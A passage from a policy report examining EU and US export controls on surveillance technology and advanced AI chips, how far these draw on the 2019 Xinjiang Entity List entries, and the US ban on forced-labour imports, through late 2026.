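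Under Article 5, the expected abuse can itself create the need for a licence, which addresses a problem that the American licensing rule of October 2020 left unresolved. Article 5 also applies to buyers that no government has put on a list.

It is much less clear that Article 5 would cover the kind of system found in Xinjiang. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as products specially designed for covert surveillance, so facial recognition on visible street cameras may not qualify. The Commission had proposed including biometric tools, but industry and some member states resisted. American exporters raised similar objections to controls on facial recognition in 2020.

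Governments have made little use of the clause. Bromley and Maletta found no reports of either an authority or an exporter notifying the other. By October 2024, five member states had used an option to impose their own licence requirement on unlisted items, but member states had never used the procedure for adopting new controls together. Some notifications may have stayed confidential, but the clause had been in force for three years by then.

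The EU's ordinary list-based controls have had more visible results. Member states denied 67 applications to export surveillance tools in 2020 and 2021, according to SIPRI (2024), and 37 in 2022. But the effect of a licensing requirement depends on how strictly officials apply it. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2023 Bulgaria approved exports to countries, including Azerbaijan, that were likely to use the equipment for repression. Bulgaria is in Wassenaar and the EU and subscribed to the code in March 2023, though most of that period came before the code.

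### SIPRI's assessment and the Initiative since 2025

SIPRI assessed the code a year after its publication. It considered the 25 subscribers influential and the code a key achievement of the 2023 summit. But it found that states still applied controls inconsistently, partly because they lacked common guidelines for judging licence applications, and warned that producers could move to countries without controls. SIPRI proposed that the subscribers write such guidelines, publish a combined list of surveillance tools, release more licensing data, help each other with enforcement and press for a global agreement.

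There is little sign that they did. In September 2025, Bromley and Maletta still found little agreed guidance on how to apply such controls and repeated most of these proposals. They listed the same 25 subscribers as in March 2023, although their list relies on documents from that year and could omit any that subscribed later.

The Trump administration had not formally ended the Initiative by then, but Bromley and Maletta thought it unclear whether the United States would keep leading it. No meeting or new subscriber since January 2025 appears to have been announced, though subscribers may have met privately. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how often BIS now refuses licences on human rights grounds, because the United States publishes only broad figures. An August 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress on licence applications each year, but only aggregate statistics will be public.

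The United States has remained active in a separate forum, the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools. By March 2026, 27 states, including the United States, had endorsed the forum's voluntary code. That code is more specific than the Initiative's about licences, which states should grant only to "a specific end-user and for a defined lawful and legitimate purpose". Italy has endorsed the code, but India and Israel have not. The code mainly covers spyware, hacking services and software vulnerabilities, so it does little about cameras or facial recognition.

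In November 2026 the United States also backed the forum's new guidelines for industry (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Human rights groups had wanted stronger rules, including mandatory switches for disabling offensive cyber tools remotely. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said that governments were taking measures at home but that there was no clear way to track them.

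## The AI chip controls and their debt to the Xinjiang listings

In October 2022, five months before the code of conduct appeared, BIS restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models, along with equipment for making them. These controls are far broader than the 2019 listing, but BIS again cited surveillance among its reasons, and it tightened the limits on several companies it had listed over Xinjiang. Whether the chip controls derive from that listing depends on how much of their purpose, targets and legal design came from it.

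### The reasons BIS gave in October 2022

Most of the explanation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) concerns weapons. The bureau wrote that the Chinese military was using advanced computing for planning, logistics, electronic warfare and radar, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It cited an American intelligence assessment that China meant to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It also used the risk of weapons of mass destruction to justify requiring Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips.

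BIS mentioned human rights four times in its explanation. It named human rights abuses alongside military modernisation in its opening remarks, and again when it described what chip-making equipment could lead to. It also wrote that China was using AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights" to monitor and track citizens. It said it would presume denial of most licence applications because of risks to US interests, including the interest in promoting human rights worldwide. This last mention matters most in practice because it concerns how officials decide on applications.

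BIS did not mention Xinjiang or the Uyghurs in explaining the chip controls. It cited its listing decisions of February 2015, June 2019 and April 2021, which all concerned supercomputers or the military, but not the Xinjiang decision of October 2019. It controlled the chips for regional stability reasons, although the EAR already had crime control, a category that covered human rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), introduced the measures as limits on "high-end chips used in military applications".

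Human rights were therefore a stated but secondary reason for the chip controls. That reason may not have come from the 2019 listing, because Congress had already named the protection of human rights as an aim of US foreign policy in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind both measures.

### The wording from 2023 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the controls in October 2023, after finding that some chips just outside them could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled chips. The introduction to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) mentions surveillance twice but never mentions human rights. BIS now referred to "high-tech surveillance applications that create national security concerns". This wording treats surveillance as a danger to the United States, whereas in 2022 BIS had also objected to its effects on the people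 being watched. The subtitle of the press release, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), mentions only Chinese military modernisation as a concern.

The earlier language returned in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips, or the trained parameters of the most advanced closed AI models, to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers. BIS warned that advanced AI could aid human rights violations "through mass surveillance", listing this danger after military uses, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

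A day later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out how chip factories should check their customers. In it, BIS warned that China might export its surveillance methods and use them to repress people abroad, and quoted the 2018 statute on human rights. In both rules, BIS based this concern on broad intelligence assessments of China and AI, not on the events in Xinjiang that led to the 2019 listing.

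The Trump administration's first regulatory agenda, from 2025, repeated the 2023 wording almost word for word. Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* quotes its description of chip controls as critical for limiting "high-tech surveillance applications that threaten U.S. national security". Because BIS reused an old sentence, the phrase is weak evidence that the new administration cared about surveillance as a human rights problem.

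### The 28 organisations marked with footnote 4

The October 2022 rule also added a new designation, footnote 4, to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Five of the eight companies listed in October 2019 received it: Dahua, iFlytek, Megvii, Yitu and Beijing SenseTime. Hikvision, Meiya Pico and Yixin did not, and neither did any of the 20 police bodies listed with them. A sixth company with the designation, the face recognition firm Intellifusion, had been listed in the Xinjiang round of June 2020.

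These companies already needed a licence for anything subject to the EAR. The mark increases the range of foreign-made goods that are subject to it, through a version of the foreign direct product rule with two tests:

1. The item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose main equipment is.
2. The seller knows that a marked organisation is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into something such an organisation makes, buys or orders.

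If Yitu designs a face recognition chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan, the chip may contain almost no American parts. Before the mark, the factory could often supply it without a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). With the mark, the factory needs a licence if it relies on the specified American tools or software, as makers of advanced chips generally do. BIS explained that ordinary controls would not work well because many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States.

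BIS gave specific reasons for 16 of the 28. It linked four to supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities, five to very fast computing with military users, and seven to the Chinese military or weapons programmes. BIS gave no individual reasons for the other 12, which include all six companies from the Xinjiang rounds.

The companies BIS chose suggest that it was targeting heavy users or designers of AI computing rather than the worst abusers. SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek all develop AI models, while police bureaus rarely buy their own chips. Dahua fits this explanation less well, because it is mainly a camera maker like Hikvision, which BIS did not mark.

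Shared targets are still the most direct connection between the two policies. BIS would probably have identified these AI companies without the 2019 listing, but because they were already listed, it could tighten the limits on them by adding a footnote.

BIS soon applied footnote 4 on grounds unrelated to Xinjiang. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 36 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022) describes a December 2022 round in which 21 AI chip organisations received footnote 4 for their ties to the Chinese military and defence industry. The same round included listings on the separate ground of human rights violations.

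### A legal method first used against Huawei

With footnote 4, BIS extended to other listed companies the version of the foreign direct product rule it had applied to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed. BIS had listed Huawei, whose entries carry footnote 1, in May 2019 over alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran, and tightened the rule against it a year later. BIS therefore first used this version of the rule in a dispute over sanctions and national security, and later applied it to companies listed over human rights.

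The main chip controls draw even less on the 2019 listing, because they depend on what is being sold rather than who in China is buying it. BIS added entries to the Commerce Control List for chips above set performance levels and for computers containing them, and required a licence to send them to China. A university hospital in Shanghai needs American permission to buy such a chip, just as the Urumqi police do. The 2019 listing restricted almost every American product, but only for 28 named buyers.

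The chip controls are closer in form to the facial recognition controls that BIS proposed in 2024 and never adopted than to the Xinjiang listings, because both also cover unlisted buyers. But the chip controls protect people only from surveillance that needs powerful chips. Hardware far below the limits can match faces against a police database, so a government that mainly wanted to stop camera surveillance would have set different limits.

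### Human rights or rivalry with China

The argument that the chip controls extend the Xinjiang policy rests on the human rights passages of 2022, the six marked companies and the renewed mention of human rights in January 2025. At the end of 2021, the Biden administration had also presented the Xinjiang listings as part of a wider policy on technology and repression. Officials who had spent several years restricting Chinese surveillance companies probably found it natural to include surveillance when they wrote the chip controls.

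More evidence supports the other reading, that military and economic rivalry drove the controls. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) linked the October rule to a speech three weeks earlier in which Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls since 2022 as part of a geopolitical effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use for advanced AI, for civilian as well as military purposes. If the main aim had been to prevent repression, there would have been little reason to restrict civilian users such as drug companies.

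Chinese officials go further and treat American concern for human rights as a pretext for holding back Chinese companies. When the chip controls appeared in October 2022, the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. The accusation about dominance is close to what Sullivan had said openly. The pretext claim fits the chip controls less well, because BIS led its announcement with military uses, and a government using human rights as a pretext would have led with human rights. Even if human rights were a pretext, that would not refute the evidence of mass detention in Xinjiang.

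The most plausible account is that BIS decided what to control, and how strictly, because of rivalry with China, and that human rights concerns were an additional reason for the controls and the source of some of the entities it listed.

### American technology in Chinese police systems

An Associated Press (AP) investigation published in September and October 2025 showed how much technology had reached the Chinese police by other routes. Its reporters used tens of thousands of leaked emails and database records from a Chinese surveillance company, confidential corporate and government documents, marketing material, and thousands of procurement records. AP concluded that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state, selling billions of dollars of technology to police, government agencies and surveillance firms over many years.

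One of its main examples was police analysis software called i2, then owned by IBM. AP reported that a former IBM sales agent, Landasoft, copied the software and used it as the basis for a system that flagged people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists. Once a local company has copied a program, it no longer needs the American export, so a later listing does not stop it from using what it copied.

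The companies that replied to AP said they had complied with export control laws, and IBM said any misuse of its older systems was outside its control. These answers may well be accurate, because much of what the companies sold needed no licence at the time, and AP found that successive Republican and Democratic administrations had allowed or even helped such sales. AP also reported that the flow of American technology to China slowed considerably from 2019, after the outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang. This is some of the better evidence that the listings and the pressure around them had an effect, although by then Chinese companies could build on or replace much of what they had bought.

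Servers, storage drives and ordinary processors are especially hard to keep from a listed buyer. Their specifications are the same for a bank as for a police station, and they often pass through distributors and local system builders. The exporter breaks the rules if it knows that a listed police bureau is the real customer, but it may see only a reseller's name. A drive sold to an unlisted contractor can end up in a police data centre with nothing in the order to suggest it.

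Companies can also avoid the list by renting computing power. Export controls apply when goods, software or technology move, and a customer who rents time on a chip over the internet never receives the chip. BIS had long treated such rentals as a service that was not itself an export. A Chinese company could therefore train a model in Malaysia or Virginia on American processors it could not have bought.

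Members of Congress tried to close this gap. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in September 2024, but it did not become law. AP counted four failed attempts between that month and autumn 2025, while technology companies and their trade associations lobbied heavily.

### Chip policy from May 2025 to November 2026

In May 2025, days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US allies had protested against the rule's effects. BIS argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and harmed relations with other countries, and did not discuss how dropping it might affect human rights.

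The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then made some sales to China easier. Since 15 January, officials have decided case by case, instead of presuming denial, on chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI processor. The limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, a measure that combines a chip's calculations per second with their precision. A separate limit applies to memory speed.

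To qualify, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not face delays because of the sale;
- the computing power of the exported chips will not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers in the same model;
- the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use;
- no organisation on the Entity List is a party to the sale or will have remote access to the chips.

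BIS justified the change by the need to maintain American technological leadership and did not mention human rights in the rule. But because of the 2019 listing, the last condition bars the Xinjiang police and the eight companies from buying these chips or renting time on them. The condition covers only listed names, so an unlisted police force elsewhere in China can qualify unless it counts as a military user. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company may also qualify.

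It is less clear whether officials can still refuse such a sale under the human rights test that BIS extended in October 2020. The new rule takes precedence when an application meets the criteria of more than one licensing policy. A literal reading of that provision could displace the older test, though case-by-case review presumably still lets officials consider the risk of abuse.

BIS's rule on remote access to rented computing, effective 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200 chips, in one data centre or a linked group of them. Data centres already above it have 90 days from the effective date to obtain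 a licence.

The rule makes it considerably harder to train a large model on rented chips. It does much less to limit surveillance, since 760 such chips could process a great deal of camera footage, and it appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, is also based on national security, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat.

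Neither the rule's summary nor the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions human rights. BIS said in the release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, one of the two chip rules of January 2025 in which human rights had reappeared.

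### The import ban on forced-labour goods

The same administration has continued to act on Xinjiang by restricting imports. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which became law in December 2021, presumes that goods involve forced labour if they are made in Xinjiang or by companies on a list separate from the BIS Entity List. Customs officers keep these goods out unless the importer can prove otherwise. The Act's list restricts what a company can sell to the United States, not what it can buy.

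On 31 July 2026 the government added 43 companies to the list, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026). They included Hunan Aihua, one of China's largest capacitor makers, and companies in medicines, metals, cotton, food and lithium. The addition was the largest so far and the first under the second Trump administration, and it brought the list from 144 names to 187. Caixin's *43家中企被美纳入所谓涉疆法案实体清单 中方表示强烈谴责* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the move baseless and a typical case of economic coercion.

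Human rights are the legal basis of this ban, so officials cannot leave them out as they did in the 2026 chip rules. The ban also has economic appeal at home. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, praised the additions to the import list for protecting the American economy against products of "slave labor" as well as for confronting abuse. Keeping out these imports helps competing American producers, whereas refusing to sell chips costs American companies revenue. That difference probably helps explain why the administration expanded the import list in the same year that it eased some chip sales to China.
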